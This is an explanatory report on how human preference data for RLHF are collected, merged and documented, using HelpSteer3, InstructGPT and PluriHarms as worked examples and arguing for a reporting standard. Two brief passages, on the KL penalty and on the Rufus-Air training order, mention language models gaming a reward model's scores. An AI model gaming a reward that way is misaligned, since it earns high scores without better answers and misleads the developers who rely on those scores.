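# What should be reported about how human feedback and preference data were collected

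## How human preference data are collected and used

Preference data are records of which of two or more answers to the same prompt a person judged better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these records to train and test models. The people who make the judgments are annotators, also called labelers, raters, contractors or crowdworkers.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Tone, politeness and creativity are hard to teach this way because they have no single correct answer to copy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In reinforcement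 learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers therefore collect comparisons, fit a second model to them that gives any answer a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

Researchers first used the technique on simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to a general-purpose assistant at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Annotators preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

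### One comparison from start to finish

The chip maker NVIDIA has released one of the largest open sets of human preference data, with enough documentation to follow a single case through every step. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company gathered judgments on 40,476 pairs of answers, and the dataset's public page, NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, includes a few complete records.

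One record starts with a request for a JavaScript program that takes a line of text, reverses the order of the words, reverses the letters inside each word, and inserts the first letter of each word between every pair of its letters. Wang and colleagues took their coding prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations volunteered by ChatGPT users, and sampled them by programming language. Two models from a set of 17 wrote the answers. Response 1 performs all three operations and also rejects input longer than 20 words. Response 2 reverses the words and the letters but doesn't insert anything. It splits off the first letter of each word and puts it back in the same place.

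Scale AI, which recruits and manages annotators, supplied the people who judged coding answers, and the project asked for work experience in software engineering. Annotators worked from written guidelines several pages long. They first checked whether to skip the task, for instance because it called for medical advice or knowledge of events after July 2024. They then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including correctness and clarity, and compared the two answers on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better). The scale had no zero, though annotators could mark both answers as invalid. They justified each choice in 10 to 50 words. For code, they also had to weigh comments and coding style. They could use a search engine but no AI tools.

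The three remaining scores for the JavaScript prompt are −1, −3 and −2. All three annotators preferred Response 1, but the first thought it needed improvement and the second thought it was a complete solution.

Wang and colleagues had asked for three to five annotators per pair, and they discarded any pair that at least one annotator had marked as invalid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three scores closest to one another and discarded the pair if those scores differed by more than two points. The JavaScript scores differ by exactly two points, so that pair is kept. Its overall preference is the average of the three scores, rounded to a whole number, which is −2.

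Training software usually needs an even simpler format. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* (2025) converts each record into a prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" answer. Any negative score makes Response 1 the chosen answer, so a slight preference (−1) and a strong one (−3) are recorded identically. If the merged score is zero, the program uses Response 1 as both the chosen and the rejected answer and logs a warning. Wang and colleagues instead left out zero scores when they trained their own reward models, so two users of the same file can treat ties differently.

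The converted pair used for training records only that Response 1 won, so it omits much of what the annotators thought. NVIDIA also collected written feedback on the two JavaScript answers. One comment on Response 1 reports a mistake in the encryption step. Another calls the code fully correct but adds that the prompt doesn't specify whether "first letter" means the first letter before or after the reversal.

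Other projects arrange the steps differently. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. To limit costs, they had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each. Commercial buyers work in batches. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which draws on his experience commissioning such data, describes a smallish contract of about $500,000 with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The buyer and vendor refine the instructions as they go, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches. A dataset from such a contract can therefore mix judgments made under different versions of the instructions.

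### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is typically a language model whose final layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number. To fit it, developers commonly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

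Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. The formula can also be used to calculate the score gap from the share of comparisons that favor A, because the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds in favor of A. If that share is 70%, the odds are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33 to 1, and the gap is ln(2.33), or about 0.85.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each choice, averaged over all comparisons. In the 70% case, the average error is 0.693 for a gap of zero, 0.611 for a gap of 0.85, and 0.727 for a gap of 2. The error is smallest at 0.85. At a gap of 2 the model is overconfident, and the error rises because the model gave a low probability to the 30% of choices that went the other way.

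Liu and colleagues explain that comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Scores of 0.85 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as 10.85 and 10, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting all scores so that the answers written by their annotators averaged zero.

The formula also contains no term for the person who made the choice. A 70% share can arise because everyone leans mildly towards A, or because seven people in ten firmly want A and the other three firmly want B. The fitted gap is 0.85 in both cases. But if three annotators judge independently, each with a 70% chance of choosing A, and the developer stores only the majority's choice, A wins about 78% of the time and the gap rises to about 1.29, even though no annotator's opinion has changed.

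A developer rarely has many judgments on one pair, so the reward model has to generalize from similar prompts and answers, which it does imperfectly. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on data from four, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by annotators in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by held-out annotators.

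The last step is to train the language model against the scores. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the developer looks for the version of the model, π, that maximizes

$$\text{average of } r(x, y) \;-\; \tau \, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. The second term measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of a reference model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning, and τ controls how heavily that drift is penalized. Without this penalty, the model may find answers that exploit errors in the reward model and score well without being any better. Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the same stored pairs of chosen and rejected answers, most often with a method called direct preference optimization.

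### Testing models and checking automated judges

Preference judgments are also used to evaluate models. Ouyang and colleagues reported as their main result that annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few examples in its prompt. Annotators who had produced none of the training data favored InstructGPT at about the same rate, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned the preferences of the annotators who trained it. But annotators were told to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. "Preferred" therefore meant somewhat different things in the training data and the results, which readers can know only because the paper reports the change in instructions.

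Arena, a public website that evaluates models by having visitors vote between two models' answers, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, according to Lambert in *Lecture 8*, part of the course that accompanies his book. Chatbot companies also collect votes from their own users by occasionally showing them two answers side by side. These votes come from people with real questions, but *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that the company has little means of separating careful votes from careless ones, because it cannot insert test questions with known answers or ask users to repeat a judgment.

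Researchers also use human judgments as the standard for evaluating automated judges, which are language models that score or compare answers in place of people. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a typical check. Four model judges and three human annotators compared a model's answers to 150 prompts before and after training, and the paper reports each group's majority verdict separately. The annotators were non-experts whom the researchers had recruited internally, and they did not know which answer came from which version. If the two majorities agree, this shows only that the automated judges resemble three non-expert colleagues of the researchers, who may not resemble the people who will use the model.

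### How much human comparisons still matter in 2026

Training now uses two other sources of feedback alongside human comparisons. Language models can write the preference labels, and for mathematics, code and similar tasks, software can often check the result without anyone's preference. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, so no percentage is available for the strongest commercial systems. Reports on models with published weights do at least show where human data are used in training.

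RLHF comes late in the training process. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a model from April, describes training on automatically checkable tasks as the primary stage of reinforcement learning. After further training on software engineering, a separate RLHF stage improves how well the model follows instructions and the general quality of interaction. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an eight-stage Amazon recipe that ends with RLHF. They put it last because a model can game a preference score more easily than a mathematical check, and a late stage leaves less time for that. The stage still had a large effect on tasks with no such check, raising the win rate on the creative-writing part of one benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%. Chang and colleagues commissioned no new human annotation, so any human judgment in their recipe came from data and models that others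 had already released.

Developers still collect new preference data, however. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes a model that NVIDIA trained to act as a teacher for conversation, mainly through RLHF on data that included newly collected preferences. Developers also reuse older human data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model trained on HelpSteer3, votes by visitors to Arena, and synthetic safety examples. Human comparisons are a smaller part of training than they were for InstructGPT, but they still shape the answers that software cannot check, and a single dataset can influence many models whose developers had no contact with the annotators.

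### What the stored dataset leaves out

Those developers inherit decisions that a file of chosen and rejected answers does not record. The people who collected the data decided who could join the annotator pool, through which vendor and after what test. They wrote the instructions, which according to Lambert people outside the laboratory normally never see, and set the pay, which affected how long annotators could spend on a hard case. They also decided which judgments to exclude. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports removing 151 out of 972 for incomplete answers, failed attention checks and other irregular behavior, and *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports removing 38% of samples, including 15% on which the annotators could not agree. Finally, they chose a rule for merging judgments. If two annotators give −1 and a third gives 1, a majority vote makes Response 1 the winner, while the HelpSteer3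 rule rounds the average to zero and excludes the pair from reward-model training.

HelpSteer3 is unusually open by these standards. Its records include up to three individual scores with the reasons for them, and the paper reproduces the guidelines and lists the countries of more than 6,400 annotators. It is still unclear why the merged scores cluster around −2 and 2 on general, scientific and coding prompts, but around zero on prompts in languages other than English. Scale AI managed the annotators for the first three groups, and Translated managed those for the multilingual prompts. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger verdicts. They also think the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would make the two answers closer in quality. How the scores should be used depends on which explanation is right,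 and finding out would require a record of how each vendor trained its annotators or a set of prompts that both groups had judged.

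## What a reader needs in order to interpret a preference dataset

A reader can interpret a preference dataset if they can tell who made each judgment, what question it answered, and which people and uses it applies to. The JavaScript record in HelpSteer3 nearly meets this standard because the dataset's documentation describes both the annotators and their guidelines. But those guidelines gave weight to comments and coding style, so if both programs had worked, the judgment might not apply to someone who never reads the code and only wants it to run.

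Official statisticians use the word in much the same way. Statistics Canada, the national statistics office, lists interpretability as one of six dimensions of data quality. Data are interpretable when users have the supplementary information they need to use them properly, such as the underlying concepts, the collection methods and some indication of accuracy. Accuracy and relevance are separate dimensions.

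To judge the quality of labels, a reader has to know what they were meant to measure. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats a label as a true value plus errors from three sources: the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable tendencies, and passing conditions such as fatigue. The paper adds a second version of the model for tasks on which each annotator can have a different true answer. Which version applies depends on what annotators were asked to do. Someone who always picks uncommented code is making mistakes if annotators were told to reward commented code, but is answering correctly if they were asked which program they would rather use.

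The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that ask the same question but each collect their own data. It warns that scientific fields use the two words in contradictory ways. A dataset with no documentation can still support reproducibility, because anyone who runs the same code on the same file of chosen and rejected answers should get essentially the same reward model, whoever the annotators were. Replication requires more information, because a second team must find similar annotators and ask them the same question. Even if that team found the same pattern of preferences, it might not know whether the annotators were expressing their own preferences or applying company policy.

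### Different opinions behind the same 70%

In dataset 1, every annotator has a 70% chance of preferring answer A to answer B. In dataset 2, 60% of the labels come from a group that prefers A 90% of the time, and 40% come from a group that prefers A 40% of the time. The pooled share preferring A in dataset 2 is also 70% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4), so a reward model learns the same score gap between A and B, 0.85, from either dataset. A model fitted to each group separately would learn a gap of 2.20 for the first group and −0.41 for the second. A developer who trains a product for the second group on all of dataset 2 will therefore train it towards A, even though that group prefers B.

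Collecting more anonymous forced choices won't show whether disagreement is lasting or random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that such data reveal only the pooled share of choices for each option. Asking the same person the same question twice does show whether disagreement is lasting or random. In both datasets, two different people disagree 42% of the time. One person answering twice gives conflicting answers 42% of the time in dataset 1 but only 30% of the time in dataset 2, where most people have firmer views.

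Saravanan and colleagues also consider people who have no preference but must choose. Suppose 40% of annotators in dataset 3 always choose A and the other 60% are indifferent and pick at random. The pooled share choosing A is again 70%, and repeating questions gives the same result as in dataset 2. Datasets 2 and 3 can be distinguished only if annotators have the option to answer "no preference".

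| | Dataset 1: everyone leans towards A | Dataset 2: two opposed groups | Dataset 3: many people indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled share for A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Score gap | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Two people disagree | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| One person gives conflicting answers | 42% | 30% | 30% |
| "No preference", if available | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Labels from people who favor B | 0% | 40% | 0% |

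The pooled result can favor a different answer from the one that would satisfy people most on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the usual reward model as the preferences of a "mythical user" who best explains everyone's choices. Suppose 60% of people choose A over B 85% of the time, and the rest choose A 5% of the time. A wins 53% of comparisons, but the score gap between A and B is 1.73 for the first group and −2.94 for the second, so the weighted average is −0.14, which favors B. This average assumes that a score point is worth the same for everyone, which not everyone will accept. Gölz and colleagues show that with one comparison per person, no method can reliably find the answer with the highest average score.

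*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) finds that knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person allows a partial correction. Public voting sites seldom have many labels per person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) cites an Arena dataset with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

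The ranking of two answers can also depend on the other answers in the comparisons. In one example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups disagree about which of two answers is best. Raising the share of a third answer among the sampled responses from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the first two, even with unlimited data. A reader therefore needs to know which models wrote the answers and how the developer paired them.

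### What the annotators were there to do

A reader who knows that dataset 2 contains two groups still has to decide what to do about the second one. Its members may be wrong, may have misunderstood the task, or may have as much right to their view as anyone else. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can have.

Annotators can have three roles. In the first, which Coyne calls extension, they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, and the designers can overrule them freely. In the second, they supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, so a designer who ignores them is ignoring information. In the third, authority, a representative group of annotators acts as a small legislature, and the designers have reason to accept its decision because of who made it, even if they would have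 decided differently.

Suppose that, for a question about the dose of a medicine, seven of ten annotators prefer answer A. Coyne recommends the evidence model here, so the reader has to know how likely the annotators were to be right. A majority vote improves on individual judgments only if each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong. If each independently recognizes the correct dose only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right just 35% of the time, and adding more such annotators lowers that further. Laypeople could easily be this unreliable, since an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The reader therefore needs to know the annotators' medical training, which reference works they could consult and whether they judged independently, while their age and politics hardly matter. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026),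 in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course on survey methods, also accept that expertise matters more than representativeness for niche tasks.

Now suppose the same seven-to-three split concerns a house style rule, such as a company's preference for a neutral tone, which is a case of extension. The three dissenters probably misread the rule, or the rule is unclear. A reader needs the rule's text as the annotators saw it, the annotators' results on test items the designers had answered, and the name or role of whoever settled hard cases. A representative sample of annotators would add little. The labels apply to that company's products, and another developer who trains on the labels will adopt the house style, perhaps without realizing it.

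Coyne asks whether an assistant should take a position on a contested political question, such as who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer. Coyne applies the authority model even though the election had a winner, because the decision to decline raises a question of democratic legitimacy. Someone who thinks only accuracy is at stake would want the evidence model and consider a representative vote irrelevant. The task alone therefore doesn't determine the annotators' role, so the developer has to state it. If their role is authority, the seven-to-three split is a vote, and the reader needs to know which public the annotators represent, how the developer selected them, who refused or was excluded, what the voting rule was and whether the company had agreed to follow the result.

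The same fact about a dataset can be reassuring if annotators were applying a rule and alarming if they were voting on behalf of the public. Removing annotators who often disagree with the designers is ordinary quality control for a style rule, but in a vote it excludes dissenting views. High agreement between annotators is a good sign when they are applying a rule, but a representative sample of a divided public should disagree.

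Coyne finds that developers rarely state which role annotators play and sometimes mix roles. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences as researchers, which is extension, but they told annotators to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, but they also discussed hard cases with them in a shared Slack channel. A reader who didn't know about those discussions would overestimate the annotators' independence. Coyne's classification is based on the papers' descriptions of their methods, so it doesn't show how the annotators understood the job.

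One comparison can also involve all three roles. An answer about vaccine policy has facts, a tone and a political position, and asking "which is better overall?" combines judgments of all three into one. Coyne therefore recommends collecting separate judgments for each. HelpSteer3 partly does this by including ratings of correctness and clarity, but its preference labels still come from the overall comparison.

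### The case for a reporting standard

A standard would require developers to report such details routinely. The argument for one has four premises, and each is open to challenge.

Choices made during collection can change the labels. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which five designs of the same labeling task produced hate-speech rates ranging from 27% to 34%, a difference that matters to someone estimating how common hate speech is. The experiment also gives some support to the view that many such changes are too small to matter. Models trained on the five sets of labels had similar balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hate speech and on everything else), from 68% to 70%, and that difference may not matter to someone choosing a classifier.

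The second premise is that readers can't work out from the labels alone how they were collected. Even with all the HelpSteer3 scores, Wang and colleagues couldn't establish why the two vendors' annotators used the scale differently. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) presents a partial exception, a statistical method that estimates a population's average preference from anonymous choices and the time people took to make them. The evidence comes from synthetic data and an existing dataset of choices between rewards at different times, so it is unclear how well the method would work when annotators spend most of their time reading long answers. The method also works only if somebody records and releases the times, and an average preference doesn't identify the people or the instructions behind it.

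The omissions do harm only if readers also rely on the labels. For code that software can test, a developer can reasonably judge a dataset by whether training on it improves the model, whoever labeled it. For tone or helpfulness, the test is usually another set of human preferences, or an automated judge that researchers checked against human preferences, so the same questions arise about the test. A higher average score could also hide a loss for people like the second group in dataset 2.

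The weakest premise is that the burden of reporting is smaller than the harm from the errors it prevents. That harm is hard to measure, and the burden varies widely. Publishing instructions that already exist takes little work, though a company may regard them as a trade secret. Asking annotators about their religion or health puts their privacy at risk. Repeating some comparisons costs money, but not necessarily much. If every pair had the shares in the example, 200 repeats would give a standard error of a little over three percentage points, which is usually enough to tell dataset 1's 42% from dataset 2's 30%. The premise is convincing for some details and doubtful for others, so a standard has to justify each item separately.

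### A test for each item

A standard should include a detail if leaving it out could hide a plausible value that would change what a reader concludes. One can test this by checking whether a conclusion still holds when the detail takes different values that occur in real projects.

Suppose a paper reports that annotators preferred one model to another 52% of the time but doesn't describe the rating interface. If the interface can shift that share by seven points, as it did the hate-speech rate, either model could be the better one. A 70% share would remain a majority after a shift of that size, but it might not after a change in the annotator pool. In dataset 2, B is preferred overall when the second group makes up more than 80% of the people, which could be true of a developer's users if they live in a different country from the annotators.

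Some details matter only for certain tasks. Annotators' political affiliation could reverse the majority preference on an election question, but it is unlikely to change which dose a group of pharmacists considers correct. A standard can therefore require it for the first kind of task and not the second.

The test depends on which values count as plausible. Someone could imagine values that make any detail matter, so the values and the size of their effects should come from experiments wherever possible. Authors can't foresee every use of their data, but they can at least apply the test to their own conclusions and to the most common reuse, training a general reward model. Anonymous annotator identifiers pass the test because others may need them, even if the original authors never do. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that when each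 label is linked to an individual, a developer can reweight the labels to reach many different compromises between people's preferences. Without that link, the developer can recover at most one of these compromises by changing the mix of questions.

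## Recruitment, screening, exclusions and machine-made labels

If a paper says only that 40 people compared the answers, a reader doesn't know where the developer found them, how it chose among them, whose judgments it discarded, or how they divided the work. Each of these can change the labels even if the others stay the same.

The source of the annotators may be the developer's own staff, a vendor, a crowd platform (a website where individuals pick up small paid tasks), volunteers, or users of a product.

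Eligibility rules determine who may take part, and screening is a test that eligible people must pass. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) gives a typical set of rules for Prolific, a crowd platform for research studies. Annotators had to live in the US or the UK, speak English as their first language, have attended college and have an approval rating of at least 95%, meaning that researchers had accepted at least that share of their past submissions. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) studied 408 Prolific workers and found that researchers had approved about 99.7% of the submissions they ruled on. A 95% threshold would probably exclude very few workers like these.

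Removal happens after judging has begun. A developer can discard a person and all their work, or individual judgments. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares people and language models at telling whether "they" refers to one person or several, discarded the work of 23 out of 41 crowdworkers. Reporting only the 18 who remained would have been accurate, but it would have hidden the fact that most of the original group had failed. Strict screening can reduce the need for removal. But unlike a screening rule, a removal rule can be written after the labels have been seen, so whoever writes it can, deliberately or not, choose the rule that gives the more convenient result.

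Stating where annotators came from doesn't tell readers how they were screened or how their annotations were filtered. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited natural language processing (NLP) papers in *Who Annotates in NLP?* and found that authors described recruitment for 90.4% of annotation tasks. The audit counts screening of crowdworkers and filtering of finished annotations as separate items.

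### How OpenAI chose the InstructGPT annotators

Ouyang and colleagues found their roughly 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Scale AI and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Some prompts touched on controversial subjects, so the researchers wanted people who could spot harmful answers and were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. They judged candidates on four criteria:

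- how often the candidate agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings
- how often the candidate agreed with the researchers' rankings of model answers
- how well the candidate answered delicate prompts, on a scale from 1 to 7
- which topics and cultural groups the candidate felt able to judge for sensitive speech

The researchers said they could not legally hire by demographic group, so they used the self-assessment as a partial substitute. They aimed for 75% agreement on both sensitivity and rankings and a writing score of 6, but these were soft cutoffs and the final choice was subjective. Their account of the selection doesn't give the number of candidates or the length of the test.

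The test's length matters because short tests are unreliable. A candidate who would agree with the researchers 70% of the time in the long run has a 42% chance of scoring at least 75% on a test of 20 items, but only a 16% chance on a test of 100.

Annotators chosen because they agree with the researchers also tend to agree more with one another. Suppose that half the candidates agree with the researchers on 85% of pairs and the other half on 55%, an average of 70%. If their judgments are otherwise independent, two candidates chosen at random agree with each other when both side with the researchers or both side against them, which happens 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If the developer hires only from the first half, agreement between annotators rises to 74.5% (0.85² + 0.15²), even though the instructions are no clearer and nobody has changed their mind. High agreement in such a pool is therefore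 weak evidence that other people would agree.

The size of this effect for InstructGPT is unknown. The separate group of annotators who produced none of the training data took no screening test, and they agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened annotators did. The effect of selection may have been small, or other differences between the groups may have hidden it.

Since the unscreened group also favored InstructGPT, the screening test probably didn't cause the main result. But both groups came from the same two vendors, so the comparison can't show what people those vendors don't recruit would have preferred. Readers couldn't have recognized this limit if the paper had described both groups simply as "contractors."

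Some screening checks whether people read carefully, rather than which opinions they hold. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* used four test questions on which earlier annotators had agreed almost unanimously. In one, a speaker recalls that a $100 payment for getting vaccinated "came in handy", and the matching label is "Support Incentives". Someone who gets this wrong probably hasn't read the passage properly. A test based on contested rankings also rejects careful people who disagree with the researchers. Readers therefore need to know both the passing score and how the developer chose the test questions.

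### When removing annotators changes the labels

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether annotators have stable preferences before deciding how to combine those preferences. They tested this on two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored AI models' answers in conversation. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be for an AI model to answer each of 150 prompts.

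Ghafouri and colleagues first checked how often the same person scored similar items at least 15 points apart. This happened in 20% of the pairs they examined in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One PRISM annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The rates depend heavily on which pairs one counts, and an appendix that uses a wider set of PRISM pairs gives 55%. Some of the differences may also be reasonable. The researchers treated two PluriHarms requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls as equivalent, but annotators rated one 15 points more harmful on average, so they may have seen a real difference.

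Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure of consistency to study the effect of removing inconsistent people. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy. For each annotator and theme, the researchers divided the variation in the person's ratings within the theme by the variation expected in a random set of their ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person rated prompts within a theme no more alike than prompts chosen at random. The researchers then split the annotators at the median ratio. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five people from the whole pool, the more consistent half or the less consistent half, and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, with a rating of 50 as the threshold.

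The paper's headline finding is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, the majority label differed from the whole pool's for 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%) when only the more consistent half of annotators voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Together that is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure probably combines both comparisons. The 13-point shift in average ratings that the paper attributes to filtering is the gap between the two halves. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much.

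A change in 11% of labels would still matter to anyone training a safety filter, but it doesn't mean the removed annotators were wrong. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts of varying severity. Suppose two annotators rate five child-safety prompts, from mild to severe. One gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the other gives 90 every time. If their ratings vary equally across the whole dataset, the first annotator has the higher ratio and is more likely to be filtered out, even though they distinguished the prompts more carefully.

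Chance could also explain some of the changes. If 55% of annotators consider a prompt harmful, a random panel of five will still vote that it is harmless about 41% of the time. Repeated draws reduce this noise, but any half of the annotators can still differ from the whole by luck. The experiment didn't include randomly chosen halves, which would have shown how many labels change when half the pool is removed at random. Because annotators rated single prompts, the size of the effect may not carry over to comparisons between two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

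The study supports requiring researchers to report their exclusion rules, because a rule that sounds like neutral quality control can shift the labels in one direction. The less consistent annotators were also more lenient, so excluding them can make the labels stricter. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a table showing that the pool's demographics were unchanged would not reveal this shift. Readers need the main result with and without the exclusions. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same comparison when researchers remove answers they suspect a chatbot wrote. A developer that releases its data can instead keep the excluded judgments in the file and mark them, so that readers can try other rules.

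Repeating questions measures consistency more directly. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

### The effective number of annotators

Even a complete account of who stayed in the pool can mislead if a few people did most of the work. The effective number of annotators corrects for this:

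$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of all comparisons made by annotator $i$. If 40 people each do one fortieth of the work, the effective number is 40. If five of them instead do 80% of the work, split equally, and the other 35 split the rest equally, each of the five has a share of 0.16 and each of the others has a share of about 0.0057. The squared shares add up to about 0.129, so the effective number is about 7.7.

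This number determines how much a dataset depends on which people happened to join. Suppose people differ in how often they choose the longer of two answers, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If 40 randomly chosen people share the work equally, the standard error in the dataset's overall rate due to the choice of people is 15/√40, or 2.4 points. With the unequal split, it is 15/√7.7, or 5.4 points. Collecting more comparisons from the same people in the same proportions won't reduce this error.

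The effective number of annotators for a whole dataset can be large even when part of the data depends on one person. If one annotator judged every medical prompt, for example, the effective number for medicine is 1. Developers should therefore also calculate it for each main language and type of task. This needs only an anonymous identifier for each annotator and takes almost no extra work.

### A count from invitation to final dataset

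Medical researchers who follow CONSORT, the reporting guideline for randomized trials, use a flow diagram to account for the patients who leave a trial at each stage. A preference dataset needs a similar count of both people and judgments. The table shows such counts for PluriHarms and for an invented set of comparisons.

| Stage | PluriHarms | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | Not reported | 600 |
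| Took the screening test | 202 | 240 |
| Passed | 202 | 120 |
| Started the main task | 108 | 100 |
| Removed afterwards | 8 | 10 |
| People in the final pool | 100 | 90 |
| Judgments collected | 16,200 | 20,000 |
| Lost with the removed people | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Removed as invalid or too fast | None reported | 600 |
| Removed because annotators disagreed | None reported | 3,000 |
| Judgments kept | 15,000 | 14,000 |

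Everyone who took the PluriHarms screening test passed it, so the test didn't narrow the pool. The main selection was Li and colleagues' later admission of 108 people on a first-come, first-served basis, which may have favored those who check the platform often. They then excluded eight people who failed at least one of three attention checks, which were prompts telling the annotator to give a rating within a certain range.

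In the invented example, the ten removed people made up 10% of those who started but had produced 12% of the judgments. The 3,000 judgments removed because people disagreed matter more, since they probably came from the most contested prompts, and without them the final dataset will make people seem to agree more than they did. A developer that reported only "6,000 low-quality judgments removed" would hide this.

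Some developers can't fill in every row. A vendor may not disclose how many people it approached, and the operator of a public website may not know how many visitors saw an invitation. These developers can start the count at the first stage for which they have a number and state that earlier counts are unavailable.

### Annotators who use chatbots

The count is also valid only if a person made each judgment. Sehgal and colleagues made the most recent estimate of how often this condition fails on Prolific, and the first based on direct observation. They matched the donated chat histories and Prolific records of 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. These workers had used ChatGPT for 1.00% of their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, with no detectable increase over time. About 68% had used it for at least one submission, but the top 5% of workers accounted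 for 64% of the assisted submissions.

The true rate could be higher, because most of these workers also used other chatbots, which the study didn't track. It could also be lower, because people who use ChatGPT every week may rely on it more than the average Prolific worker does. Help from ChatGPT was more common in longer tasks, so the rate may be higher for preference annotation that involves reading long answers.

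An earlier study shows how much the platform can matter. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use in fewer than 10% of responses on Prolific but more than 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another crowd platform, even though every participant on both had an approval rating above 98%. The sample was small (250 people), and the researchers could not be certain who had used AI. They also studied written answers, and people may be more tempted to use a chatbot for writing than for clicking on a choice. The often-cited estimate that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI dates from 2023 and comes from a text summarization task, which chatbots do particularly well.

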